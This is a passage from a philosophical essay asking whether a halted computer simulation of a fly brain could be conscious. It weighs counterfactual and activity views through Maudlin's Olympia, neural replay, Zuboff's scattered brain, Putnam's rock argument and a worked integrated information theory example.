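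No counterfactual about how the halted program would respond *now* is still true of it, but the ones about what it would do if someone resumed it are. Given a different input *i*′, a running program would move from its state *x* to δ(*x*, *i*′), while a halted one would stay at *x* unless someone also restarted the updates.

Someone who thinks the halted fly simulation is conscious could reply that it still has its abilities and the halt only prevents it from using them. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it, and the halted program may keep its dispositions in the same way. But a glass can be fragile without breaking, so they would also have to show that having these dispositions is enough for an experience.

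Unlike most halted programs, Olympia's blocked copies would start by themselves if the water level were wrong, because a chain connects each one to a float. A programmer could give a fly simulation the same ability to respond while halted by letting it halt whenever its network is quiet and resume as soon as a stimulus arrives.

This is rather awkward for anyone who relies on counterfactuals alone. Two halted simulations could have the same stored state, with only one connected to a trigger that would restart it if a stimulus arrived. If readiness to respond were enough for experience, only the simulation with the trigger would feel anything, even though no stimulus ever arrives and neither the trigger nor the program does anything. Disconnecting the trigger would end the experience, just as the rusting chain was supposed to end Olympia's toothache.

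### Does the armature have the toothache?

One response to Maudlin is to accept that the bare armature has the experience. Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses running a program with carrying out a particular calculation. A calculation depends only on what the machine does at the time, while whether the machine is running a given program also depends on what it would do with other inputs.

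Her example is a multiplying machine that only ever receives pairs in which one number is zero. Its output is always zero, so it looks like a machine that computes a constant function. To know that it multiplies, we would have to know that it has further parts for handling other numbers, and those parts never do anything. She says Maudlin's reasoning would also rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which is absurd.

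Hardcastle concludes that the armature has the phenomenal state, because it gives the right output for the input it receives, but that it is not a "conscious system", because it would fail with other inputs. This keeps the activity thesis, but she has to accept that a machine that ignores its data can have a toothache, which the necessity claim was meant to rule out. The comparison with multiplication doesn't make that easier to believe, because whether a machine that returns zero has "really" multiplied may depend partly on how we classify it, but whether it is in pain doesn't seem to.

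She also imagines the wind blowing leaves into a configuration that mimics her brain state on waking, and says the leaves would instantiate her phenomenal state for a moment. If a configuration is enough for experience, a halted simulation meets that requirement for as long as the halt lasts. This is an odd consequence, since she says elsewhere that experiences depend on concurrent activity.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also concludes that removing unused parts leaves experience unchanged, but he uses this to argue against computationalism. He introduces the idea with an example from Alan Turing, a wheel that moves to the next of its three positions every second unless someone applies a brake, and that lights a lamp in the third position.

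| | At position 1 | At position 2 | At position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | moves to 2 | moves to 3 | moves to 1 |
| Brake on | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

If the brake stays off, the machine uses only the top row. Someone who knew this in advance could delete the bottom row, and the wheel would still go through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and light the lamp on time.

Bishop then imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences. It looks at a red square and reports the colour. Knowing the input, an engineer deletes the unused state transitions one by one, until the robot can only go through a single fixed sequence. If the original robot sees bright red and the final one sees nothing, some deletion must have dimmed or ended the experience. But each deletion removes only instructions that the robot would never have carried out. Bishop finds it implausible that removing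 them could change the experience, so he concludes that the final robot has the same experience as the first.

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues allows a similar deletion. Even under the strongest sugar stimulation, 126,945 of its neurons send no signals, so a programmer could delete them without changing any spikes. But their voltages change slightly, so deleting them would remove some activity as well as unused possibilities.

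According to Bishop, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a robot whose program is intact but whose camera has a fault, so that its image memory always contains a red square. That robot is also insensitive to its surroundings, yet we would expect it to go on seeing red, as a person might when hallucinating. This doesn't answer the objection, because the faulty robot's program, unlike the clockwork robot's, would still have responded if the numbers in its image memory had been different.

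Bishop further argues that almost any physical object can match a fixed sequence of states, so if the final robot is conscious, practically everything is. Maudlin doesn't need this step. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes counterfactual requirements prevent ordinary objects from computing everything.

Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, replies to Bishop that counterfactuals are a normal part of physical explanation. We explain why a bridge held by citing the loads its beams could bear, including loads they never carried. He adds that if possibilities that never happen could explain nothing, computational states couldn't even explain what computers do. And two machines that would act differently in other circumstances must also differ in some actual physical respect, such as the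 contents of their memory.

All of this is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about the second block. Maudlin never denied that the piece of metal is an actual physical difference. The difficulty is explaining how it can matter to a toothache without influencing anything that happens during the toothache.

According to one theory of perception, seeing an object involves expecting how it would look if the viewer moved. Chrisley suggests that this expectation is a disposition to produce the computational state that would go with the new view. On this account, a person's present experience of a tomato as round depends partly on states that never occur, and researchers who look only at current brain activity will miss part of what the experience depends on.

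If he is right, at least some idle structure should matter to experience. It is much less clear that blocked copies of Klara could matter to a toothache, which needn't involve any expectations about movement. A paused fly simulation would also be a poor candidate for an experience that does involve such expectations, since its program won't produce the next view of anything until someone resumes it.

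### Computing without the spare parts

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both the activity thesis and computationalism by redefining what it takes to run a program. On his account, computational activity depends only on changes in the material that does the computing. A system doesn't need extra structure, so it can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

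A pocket calculator with a broken 7 key makes this plausible. It can still add 2 and 3, and this counts as addition whether or not the key is repaired. In the same way, Klara could run the program on the original tape even if the parts needed for other tapes were missing. If so, the second block and the rusting chains make no difference, because the copies of Klara were never needed for the computation.

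On Klein's account, a halted fly simulation has nothing for an experience to correspond to, because no computation is taking place. The stored simulation may keep its dispositions, but the material isn't changing in the way the program requires.

It is hard to say how much a system can lose before it stops computing. If an engineer strips Klara of everything not needed for one tape, the remaining machine works only for that tape, as does the armature. Klein could point out that each step in the stripped Klara still depends on the float's reading at the previous step, whereas the armature moves on regardless. But that dependence concerns what would have happened after a different reading, so this reply relies on counterfactuals again.

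The philosopher Gary Bartlett argued in 2012 that Klein's attempt fails and that computationalists face a dilemma. If a system can compute without being sensitive to other inputs, rocks and pails of water may be performing the computations that are supposed to produce experience, which leads to a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found almost everywhere. If a system must be sensitive to other inputs to compute, machinery that does nothing on this occasion helps determine whether there is any experience, and the activity thesis is false.

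One can reject the activity thesis without accepting that every idle part is relevant. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) rejects the thesis but requires less than the ability to handle every input. On its account, a computer that would "derail", or go off course, on the wrong input still carries out some computation, perhaps one sufficient for consciousness. A system that only replays the right activity, without checking at each step whether it has derailed, does not carry out such a computation.

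That middle position is helpful, but it may count too many machines as performing the computation behind the toothache. Suppose the armature keeps its floats but loses all the copies of Klara, so a moving float now stops the machine. It still checks that every trough is right before carrying on, yet it is hardly more complicated than the bare armature. *The Many Computations Interpretation* therefore needs a further reason to deny that this machine performs the computation.

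Klein has also objected that Olympia is the wrong kind of machine to test computationalism. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports his point that Olympia resembles an oracle machine, a theoretical device that looks up answers in an outside source instead of working them out. Someone had to run the computation beforehand to know where to put the rods and floats. On this view, consciousness could not depend on that kind of computation.

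This seems right as a description of Olympia, but anyone who accepts it grants much of Maudlin's argument. Olympia follows the machine table on every tape, so computationalists can exclude it only by adding a condition about how the machine gets from one state to the next. Maudlin himself concluded that a program's structure is not enough for consciousness without the right causal structure, and he allowed that a silicon or even a hydraulic brain might have both.

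### Which parts have to be active?

Kanai and Ma's requirements point towards such a condition. They hold that a computation relevant to consciousness must belong to the system's own causal organisation, in which the states constrain one another in ways that interfering with the system or changing its inputs would reveal. On one possible reading, an unused possibility counts only if the component that carries it is active in producing the system's present state. Klara's gears would meet this condition, because the same gears would have taken a different step if the tape had been different. Olympia's alternatives lie in separate machines that do nothing, so they don't count, and adding a second block to them makes no relevant difference.

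This condition favours the running fly simulation over the paused one. While the program runs, the processor circuit that computes a neuron's next voltage is active, and it would have computed a different value from a different input. Once the program halts, the circuit stops working on the fly, so the simulation's unused possibilities no longer count. Someone who thinks the paused fly could still be conscious could reply that the circuit was active when it produced the fly's present state at the last update. Anyone who adopts the condition would then have to say whether a component must be active now or only have been active when the state arose.

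In an ordinary computer, it also isn't obvious what counts as one component. When the programmer corrupts the instructions for firing, the circuit that compares voltages with the threshold is active, but the memory that holds those instructions isn't contributing anything. The fault is irrelevant to experience if the memory is a separate component, but it matters if memory and processor form one component. In that case, a normal program raises the same puzzle as the second block.

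Conscious Entities' *a new light on computation* (2012) describes an argument by Muhlestein that involves no idle machinery, only a computer that works with light. Shining extra light on it leaves the run unchanged but removes the computer's ability to have gone another way. The parts that lose this ability are the ones doing the computing, so a rule that excludes dormant parts doesn't help. Muhlestein concludes that computation is not sufficient for consciousness. But unlike Maudlin's piece of metal, the extra light physically affects the process, so a defender of the activity thesis could say that the activity is no longer quite the same.

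The dispute is still open. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the problem of counterfactuals among 14 challenges to consciousness in digital systems. They disagree with one another about how strong the challenges are.

Anaesthetics might seem to offer evidence from living brains. Klein's later chapter mentions xenon, a chemically inert gas that removes consciousness at high concentrations, although nobody fully understands how. If xenon did this only by disabling mechanisms that were already idle, that would count against the activity thesis.

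Anaesthetics change what the brain is doing, so their effects can't show whether idle mechanisms matter. A proper test would need a drug that disabled only neurons that weren't going to fire anyway and left all other activity unchanged. But a patient given this drug would speak and behave exactly as they would have without it, so nothing they said could tell us whether their experience had stopped.

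## Would a recording or a stored copy be conscious too?

If a halted fly simulation feels something because its state is intact, other things that preserve part of a mind may have as good a claim to be conscious. The candidates include a brain under replay, a film of a brain, a book of numbers and, on one argument, any rock. In replay, an experimenter records the activity of every neuron during an experience and later forces the same activity on the same neurons, which fire as before but no longer drive one another. This removes more than a drug that disabled only idle neurons, which would change what the brain could have done but not what it does.

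### Forcing a brain to repeat itself

Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine doing this to a person in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022). A woman looks at a green light and presses a button when she sees it, while a machine records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then take her through three stages, and at each one the reader has to decide whether she still sees green.

In the first stage, an amplifier attached to each neuron injects the current needed to keep the neuron's voltage equal to the recorded one. This technique is called a voltage clamp and is routine for single cells. Experimenters have used it to replay a recorded spike at a giant synapse in a squid, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike. In the woman's brain, the clamps override every other influence on the neurons' voltages. Neuron *a* still fires just before neuron *b*,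 but the replay machine now causes both spikes. Her finger presses the button again because the neurons that move it are also under replay, so the press is no evidence of what she sees.

In the second stage, the experimenters use light to block every synapse. The signals between neurons already made no difference, so each neuron fires exactly as it did in the first stage. In the third stage, surgeons cut the visual cortex free, first leaving it in place and then taking it out of her head. They can keep cutting until each neuron sits alone in a different place, still firing at the same times as before.

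The thought experiment is directed against the hypothesis that firing neurons cause consciousness. If the woman stops seeing green in the first stage, the hypothesis is false, since the firing hasn't changed. If she still sees green, it is hard to say at which later stage she would stop, because those stages don't change the firing either. Supporters of theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field could say she stops at the surgery, which alters the field. Without some such addition, the hypothesis implies that at the end of the sequence there is still an experience, spread across scattered cells.

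The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro on a similar sequence, in which a person waves to herself in a mirror for 30 seconds. Of the voters, 70 per cent thought the experience would survive replay, 28 per cent thought it would survive blocked synapses, and 24 per cent thought it would survive scattering. When a mix-up over time zones made the neurons fire in the wrong order, 11 per cent still said yes. The largest drop came when the synapses were blocked, although this changes none of the spikes. The blogger also draws the line there, because a brain without working synapses can't store a memory of the event. But the person could have had the experience and forgotten it, so the missing memory only explains why she couldn't report it later.

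Gidon and colleagues ask why replaying the activity of a brain should differ from replaying that of a stomach or a heart. A stomach made to repeat every contraction and release of enzymes would digest food, and a heart made to repeat its contractions would pump blood. The comparison works for organs whose job is to act on something else, but other activities depend on how the participants respond to each other. Two answering machines could play back both halves of an old telephone call and make all the same sounds, but nobody would be having a conversation. The dispute is over whether seeing green is more like pumping blood or more like having a conversation.

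They also suggest that evidence might come from blind people with electrodes in the visual cortex, who can see shapes and even colours. If neurons have to influence one another for there to be an experience, stimulating an ever larger area should at some point weaken the experience instead of enriching it. But reports would be a poor test. Suppose engineers clamped someone's whole visual cortex to a recording and left the rest of the brain free. The free part would receive the same spikes as when the person really saw green, so the person would say "green" whether or not the clamped part contributed any experience.

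A simulated fly would be much easier to replay than a person. A recording of every voltage in one second of the boat.horse simulation contains about 1.7 billion numbers and fits on a memory stick. In the two-neuron program, a replay would write 9, 0, 6 and 5 into neuron A at the four steps, whatever input A received. This would reproduce all the activity, but each number would no longer depend on the numbers before it. The halted program, in contrast, still has its rule and wiring but has no activity.

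### A clamp with nothing to correct

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) implements the first stage as a small computer simulation. It has two input nodes, which represent the relay between eye and cortex, and a ring of five neurons, each of which receives signals from the three before it. Green light turns on both inputs, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one input, and only one neuron fires. The simulation is a placeholder for whatever computation might produce experience, and the paper invites readers to substitute a more elaborate one.

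They recorded the network's response to green light and played it back through simulated voltage clamps. With no light, the clamps supplied the current the inputs would have supplied. With red light, they supplied only the current that was missing, and all five neurons fired as they would for green. With green light, the clamps injected no current, because every voltage was already correct.

In that last case, the neurons drive one another just as they would with the clamps off. But if the light had been red, the clamps would have forced the green pattern on them anyway, so the network can no longer respond to colour. Gidon and colleagues call the clamps a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that anyone who thinks experience depends on computation has to say that switching the clamps on changes or ends the experience, even though the clamps do nothing to the neurons. They take this as a reason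 to doubt that computation produces consciousness. They suggest instead that the possibilities that matter are those built into living tissue, which no one can erase without changing the tissue.

The outcome follows from how a voltage clamp works, so the simulation illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it. But the argument improves on Maudlin's rusting chains in one respect, because it doesn't need idle copies of the machine. Every neuron operates and influences its neighbours.

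A computationalist can reply that the clamps aren't part of the system that does the computing. Each neuron still fires because of what its neighbours did, and different signals would have pushed it in a different direction before the clamp intervened. Gidon and colleagues answer that the functional organisation has plainly changed, since the clamped network responds to a red light as if it were green. But they also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that supports the computationalist. In it, a man decides to do something immoral, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt held the man responsible, because the device played no part in what he did. By the same reasoning, clamps that inject no current play no part in what the network computes.

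This reply applies to a running network that someone is guarding, but not to a halted one, because no neuron in a halted network is influencing any other.

### A bath for every neuron

The 2022 experiment updates *The Story of a Brain*, by the philosopher Zuboff (1981), about a young man whose body is rotting away. His friends keep his brain alive in a bath and feed it patterns of firing that give him pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. Signals sent by wire between the halves would arrive too late, so the friends fit each half with a cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves then no longer need to be in the same laboratory or run on the same day. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant, and billions of people across the galaxy take part.

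At each change, a worried man called Cassander, or one of his successors, asks whether the experience needed what they have just given up. They first give up the closeness of the brain's two halves, then the causal connection between the halves and their timing. Each time, the others answer in much the same way, that the change would make no difference to the neurons.

An attendant named Spoilar eventually realizes that if one neuron can stand in for any other of its type, then one neuron of each type, firing once, is enough for every possible experience. Such neurons are already firing in everyone's head. His own experiences are then no evidence that he has a brain or that the baths exist, so the reasoning undermines the physiology it started from.

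The friends' answer shows that the young man could not notice or report a change, but there may still have been one. Similarly, a simulation's later reports don't establish what happened during a pause. Using wires seems harmless because each half would still respond to the other, and it is hard to see why distance alone should matter. More is lost with the cartridges, because the signals each half receives no longer depend on what the other half is doing.

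Computationalists can object at that point, and Maudlin had to design Olympia with such objections in mind. A neuron's functional role in a living brain is what excites it and what it excites in turn. A neuron in a bath with a cartridge has lost that role, because it excites nothing and would fire on schedule whatever the others did. Olympia has blocked copies of Klara to restore the missing responses, but Zuboff's scattered brain has no such backup. So a computationalist can deny that the scattered brain is conscious without first deciding whether Olympia is.

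Zuboff's story appeared in *The Mind's I*, an anthology in which Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) comment on each piece. They first ask what the cartridges would have to contain, and compare them to devices that would replace television during a strike by generating ten channels of realistic programmes. Composing all that without filming anything real would be practically impossible. To show that the arrangement matters as well as the parts, they then ask whether a similar argument would make books unnecessary, since a printer could just print the alphabet once.

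That answer works well against Spoilar, who discards the arrangement. It works less well for a cartridge filled from a recording of a real brain, because the recording preserves the arrangement. It doesn't work at all for a saved fly simulation, which keeps every number in its place.

### A film with the light off

The computer scientist Bruno Marchal devised another argument of this type, the movie graph argument, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* retells. Marchal imagines an artificial brain made of a network of small elements in a glass plate. The elements signal to one another with light, so a camera can film the whole network at work. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate. The projected light excites the elements just as their neighbours used to, so the plate goes through the same states.

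He then removes parts that seem to do nothing. The plate has no effect on the film, so he takes it away. That leaves the projector's lamp with nothing to light up, so he switches it off. Only a strip of film moving through a dark projector remains. But motion is relative, so a film moving past a still observer is equivalent to a still film with an observer moving past it. If the film is conscious because it moves, then its consciousness depends on whether someone is walking past, which is absurd.

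Marchal's argument has a gap at the step where he removes the plate. The plate had no effect on the film, but the film affected the plate by lighting up its elements in the right pattern. Anyone who thinks experience depends on activity in the plate's network can therefore say that the experience ended when Marchal removed the plate.

*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* raises a different doubt, because the film is a recording of an earlier process. If the original experience had been different, the film would have been different too. Playing the film may therefore reproduce traces of that earlier experience without creating a new one. The same could be true of a saved simulation. If the fly tasted sugar at the last update, the file records the state that accompanied the taste, but storing the file need not prolong the taste.

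### A book of Einstein's brain

A film has to move to show anything, but in "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", a dialogue Hofstadter wrote for the same anthology, the mind is in a book. The book lists every neuron in Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with numbers for how easily each neuron fires and how it connects to the others. At one page for each of some 86 billion neurons, it would fill a large library. To ask Einstein a question, a person looks up which neurons his ears would have excited, follows the numbers from page to page, changes them as the instructions require, and converts the result into words.

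If the right computation is enough for experience, it seems it should be enough here too, as long as the reader makes no mistakes. The work would be very slow. A clerk who did the same for the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, at one neuron a minute without a break, would need 88 days for one update and about 2,400 years for one simulated second.

Then the clerk closes the book and goes to bed. The closed book is a halted simulation on paper, like the printout of the fly's state but with the rules included. Only the clerk, who served as the machinery for carrying out each step, is missing.

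### Scattered states

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) also drops the requirement that the states occur in order. Its character Paul Durham experiments on a computer copy of himself. The copy counts to ten while its states are computed at longer and longer intervals, then out of order, and then on machines scattered around the world. The copy notices nothing unusual. Durham concludes that the states belong together because of what they contain, wherever and whenever they occur, and don't need a computer to put them in sequence. If so, the states of any possible mind can be found among the scattered events of the universe, which he calls dust.

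However, nobody can compute the states of such a program from scratch in a jumbled order. In the two-neuron program, step 3 depends on the numbers from step 2. A scrambled run therefore has to reuse results from an earlier, orderly run, so its states must match the orderly ones. The copy's smooth counting shows only this match. If there was an experience, the orderly run may have produced it.

Durham's dust also lacks the causation between states that Hofstadter's book keeps. When the clerk works through the book with a pencil, each state leads to the next, whereas none of the scattered states in the dust leads to another. A believer in the dust theory can answer that causation is only a pattern among states, and that the dust contains the pattern. If that is right, the dust lacks nothing, but there is also no difference between a process and a list of its stages.

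### Can a rock run the program?

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar result without using fiction. He argued that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. His proof for automata without inputs uses two facts about an object such as a rock. The first is that outside influences keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. The second is that physical law and those influences together determine how each state leads to the next.

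We can therefore label the rock's states as we like. To make the rock run the two-neuron program (treating A's constant input as part of the rule), we call its state during the first second "A at 6, B at 8", its state during the next second "A at 9, B at 4", and its state during the third "A at 0, B at 2, spike on its way to B". If the program returns to an earlier state, two different states of the rock share a label. With these labels, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order, and each state causes the next. If that is all it takes to run a program, and running the right program is enough for experience, then every rock has every experience that running a program could produce.

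In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock actually did. To implement a program, he argued, a system must also be one that would have followed the program from other states. In the program, if B had been at −2 after step 2, it would have stayed silent at step 3. No state of the rock is labeled "B at −2", so nothing about the rock makes this true.

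Chalmers then found this condition still too weak. An object with a reliable clock and a dial could satisfy it for any automaton without inputs, because each starting state could have its own dial setting. So he required the states to have parts. The state of a neural simulation is a list with an entry for each neuron. An implementation needs a separate physical part for each entry, and those parts have to affect one another as the program's rule specifies. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no part that corresponds to neuron A and acts on another part that corresponds to neuron B.

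This requirement is very hard to meet. Even if each of the 127,400 neurons in the fly model could only fire or stay silent, the model would have 2¹²⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 38,000 digits, and the rule determines what follows each of them. Putnam's labels for one simulated second cover only a single path of 10,000 steps.

Chalmers's reply gives computationalists a principled way to exclude rocks, but it also counts against a halted program. The halted computer has a separate part for each neuron, which the rock lacks, but until someone resumes the program, the number stored for A has no effect on the number stored for B. So a computationalist who excludes the rock for lacking the right causal connections cannot easily claim that the halted fly feels something because its computation is going on. They would have to argue that it feels something because of its stored state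 alone.

### From the halted program to the book

These cases do not form a single series in which each has a little less than the one before.

| Case | Is the right activity going on? | Are the parts affecting one another as the program requires? | What would it take to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running simulation | Yes | Yes | Nothing more |
| Replay on the same neurons | Yes | No | More recording |
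| Scattered neurons with cartridges | Yes | No | More recording |
| Film in a can | No | No | More film |
| Halted simulation | No | No | Something that restarts the updates |
| Closed book with its rules | No | No | Someone to do the sums |
| Labelled rock | Only by our choice of labels | No | More labels |

Someone who thinks consciousness depends on activity might say that the woman under replay sees green and the halted fly feels nothing, while someone who thinks it depends on an intact state could say the reverse. Both views are consistent, so the strangeness of a conscious recording is no argument against a conscious halted program. The closed book is harder to separate from the halted simulation, because their answers differ only in the last column.

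A computer can resume by itself if someone has set a timer, while a book needs a reader, but this difference probably doesn't affect present experience. Suppose a robot is set to start doing the book's sums on Friday, and on Wednesday someone removes its battery. If the ability to resume mattered to present experience, removing the battery would end a feeling in the book without changing anything on its pages. The same problem arose for the trigger on a halted simulation. It is much more plausible that the battery affects only what can happen on Friday.

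Someone who thinks the paused fly is conscious could point instead to how its state is stored. When engineers stop a processor's clock, the voltages that encode the next numbers to be processed are already in the circuits and will drive the next step as soon as the clock restarts, whereas numbers printed in a book do nothing until someone interprets them. This is a real physical difference, but most paused simulations are like the book in this respect, because a fly saved on a disk does nothing until a computer reads it and loads it into memory. Even for the stopped processor, the difference concerns how the next step would come about, and it is hard to see why being about to have an experience should count as having one.

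So anyone who thinks a stored state is enough for consciousness in a halted program should accept that a book recording that state would be conscious too. Extending this conclusion to a rock requires the further assumption that any key can be used to decode the state. Suppose a page reads "7, 7". The key "subtract 7 from the first number and 5 from the second" turns this into "0, 2", the voltages of neurons A and B after step 2. Such a key exists for any page of the right length, so if every key were allowed, every such page would contain the fly's brain state.

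Such a key already contains the information it is supposed to extract from the page, and another key would turn the same page into a different fly. Hofstadter and Dennett mock a similar claim in their comments on Zuboff, describing a man who says he owns a perfect copy of Michelangelo's *David* but shows his visitor an uncarved block of marble that he hasn't "unpacked". A defender of the conscious book can therefore rule out the rock by allowing only simple codes that don't depend on what the page says. That rule makes sense for people who want to read the page, but it is less clear why a feeling in the paper should depend on how easily someone could decode it.

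Strangeness alone doesn't prove that a closed book isn't in pain, but the practical consequences of saying it is are harder to accept. Operators routinely make backups, and if a stored state is enough for pain that lasts as long as the state does, ten backups of a fly halted in pain would add ten years of pain for every year they were kept. Printing the file would add more. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt that a stored state is enough, and that reason also applies to the original halted program.

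### People who accept the conclusion

Some people accept everything this argument implies. One programmer who had read Egan's novel started with a simulated human brain, which he assumed was conscious. He then considered a slower run, a playback from disk, a list of the states on paper, and finally the numbers themselves, which exist whether or not anyone writes them down. He concluded that nobody needs to run a simulation for its experiences to exist, because the universe is a timeless mathematical structure.

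Marchal argues for a related view using a program he calls the universal dovetailer. It runs every possible program by taking a step of one, then a step of another, and adding new programs as it goes. A fly simulation inside it would be halted nearly all the time, with longer and longer waits between its steps. If the right computation is enough for experience, the dovetailer would eventually produce every possible experience, whatever hardware it ran on. Marchal infers that the physical world we observe cannot be fundamental. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* considers the reply that many universes exist and that the unused possibilities in Maudlin's machine really happen in some of them. But it concludes that a multiverse that large would also contain all possible human experiences, so the underlying matter would again explain nothing about what we observe.

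These views face Spoilar's problem because they start from facts about brains and computers but imply that those facts are irrelevant to experience. Egan himself has written that he doesn't take the dust theory very seriously. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, far more observers would find themselves in chaotic surroundings than in a world as orderly as ours.

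These views also give no special status to a paused simulation. If the numbers alone are enough for consciousness, the fly's next second of pain already exists, even though no computer has calculated it, and so does every other second the fly could ever have. Saving or deleting the file would not change which of these experiences exist.

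## What theories of consciousness say about a system that is doing nothing

Scientists who work on consciousness assume that studying brains can help tell us which systems have experiences, which it couldn't do if numbers alone could be conscious. They try to explain, for example, why people are conscious when they dream but not in dreamless sleep, and then apply the explanation to other systems. Most of their theories explain experience by the brain's activity. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, instead explains it by how the brain's parts can affect one another, so it looks like the theory most likely to allow experience in a halted simulation.

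Tononi and Boly (2025) argue in *Integrated Information Theory* that "being is not happening", meaning that an experience is a structure that exists here and now. On their view, even the feeling that time flows is part of this static structure, so neurons that stay in one state for about 30 milliseconds could support the experience of a one-second phrase of music (a version of the retentional model). If they are right, the first premise of the argument from occurrence is false, because experiences aren't things that happen. But they take the structure to consist of causal powers, and pausing the simulation may remove those powers even though it leaves every stored number intact.

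### How IIT measures a system's power over itself

IIT begins with features that its proponents believe every experience has, such as being a single whole and being one particular experience out of a vast range of possible ones. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have matching features. They conclude that it must have power over its own states, and must have this power as a whole, not just part by part.

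Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, turn this idea into a calculation:

1. Put the system into each of its possible states in turn and record how likely each next state is. Hold everything outside the system fixed in its present condition.
2. Work out how much more likely the system's present state makes some particular next state than chance would. Do the same for the previous state.
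3. Cut the system into parts by replacing the signals between them with random noise, and work out how much of that power disappears.
4. Find the cut that makes the least difference, allowing for the number of connections it severs. The loss across that cut is the system's integrated information, φ*s*.
5. Compare overlapping sets of elements. Only the set with the highest φ*s*, called a complex, counts as conscious.

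For the next state, the loss across a cut is

φ*e* = *p*(*s*′ | *s*) × log₂[ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) / *p*cut(*s*′ | *s*) ],

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the next state that the system most strongly specifies, and *p*cut is the probability once noise has replaced the signals. A similar formula covers the previous state, and the smaller of the two results counts. The unit is the ibit, short for "intrinsic bit". A further calculation looks at the causes and effects of every subset of elements in the complex. IIT takes the total, Φ, as the amount of experience and the pattern of these causes and effects as what the experience is like.

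A complex of *n* on-off elements can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets, so nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. As a rougher test, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the response is. Tononi and Boly report that the response is always complex when people are awake or dreaming, and simple in dreamless sleep or dreamless anaesthesia. In deep sleep the neurons still fire, but almost any input leads to the same brief silence.

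These results are good evidence that human experience goes with a capacity for varied, connected responses. A paused simulation lacks that capacity, since a pulse would produce no response until someone resumed the program. But the results can't show that the capacity would be enough for experience without any activity, because the brains in these experiments were always active.

### Two elements that copy each other

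Suppose a system has two elements, A and B, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each takes the state the other had. Both are off, so they stay off. But if someone switched A on, B would come on at the next tick.

If we stop the clock, each element keeps its own state, like a bit in a memory chip, instead of copying its neighbour. If someone then switches A on, A stays on and B stays off.

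| | Running | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| Next state if nobody interferes | both off | both off |
| Next state if someone switches A on | A off, B on | A on, B off |
| Chance of "both off" next, given the present state | 1 | 1 |
| The same chance, averaged over all four starting states | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Information the pair specifies about its next state | 2 ibits | 2 ibits |
| Chance of "both off" next, with noise on both connections | 1/4 | 1 |
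| Integrated information, φ*s* | 2 ibits | 0 |

These figures are derived from the formulas of Albantakis and colleagues and are not a published result. The calculation treats the stopped clock as a fixed outside condition. In the running pair, noise on both connections makes each element's next state random, so the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 ibits. With noise on only one connection, the loss is 1 ibit. Both cuts therefore lose 1 ibit per connection, and under the theory's rule for ties, the larger loss of 2 ibits counts. The calculation for the previous state gives the same answer.

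The halted pair determines its next state with the same certainty, but only because each element determines its own. Adding noise to the connections therefore changes nothing, and the result is log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0. On this derivation, IIT can imply that a quiet system has experience and that a halted one with exactly the same numbers does not. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes a system at a fixed point as dynamically "dead" but possibly "alive" in its experience. The running pair is at a fixed point in this sense, because it would respond if anything disturbed it.

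Tononi and Boly also require that a system have more than one possible next state, which a perfectly reliable pair seems not to have. Real hardware, though, makes occasional errors. If each running element copies wrongly one time in ten, the formulas give about 1.37 ibits for the running pair and still 0 for the halted one.

Each halted element still controls its own next state, so it might count as a tiny complex by itself. Tononi and Boly call such things "ontological dust" and say that they would not be conscious in any meaningful way. A stopped machine might then contain many of these tiny complexes without having an experience such as the taste of sugar.

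Someone who thinks the halted pair is conscious could object that the copying rule doesn't fix how long a tick lasts, so the pair may still be copying during a pause, just very slowly. Albantakis and colleagues allow updates of any length and choose the length that gives the highest φ*s*. An update long enough to include the restart would let A influence B. But the restart comes from outside the pair, and the calculation holds outside conditions as they are now, with the clock stopped. The theory treats the clock as outside because a part belongs to a system only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it, and an ordinary clock ticks regardless of what A and B do.

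This reasoning gives a different answer for a halted program with a trigger that any stimulus would set off. If switching A on would restart the clock, B would come on as before, so under IIT the pair counts as quiet rather than halted. Disconnecting the trigger would then end the experience, but IIT's proponents already accept consequences of this kind for brains.

### Can silent neurons affect what someone sees?

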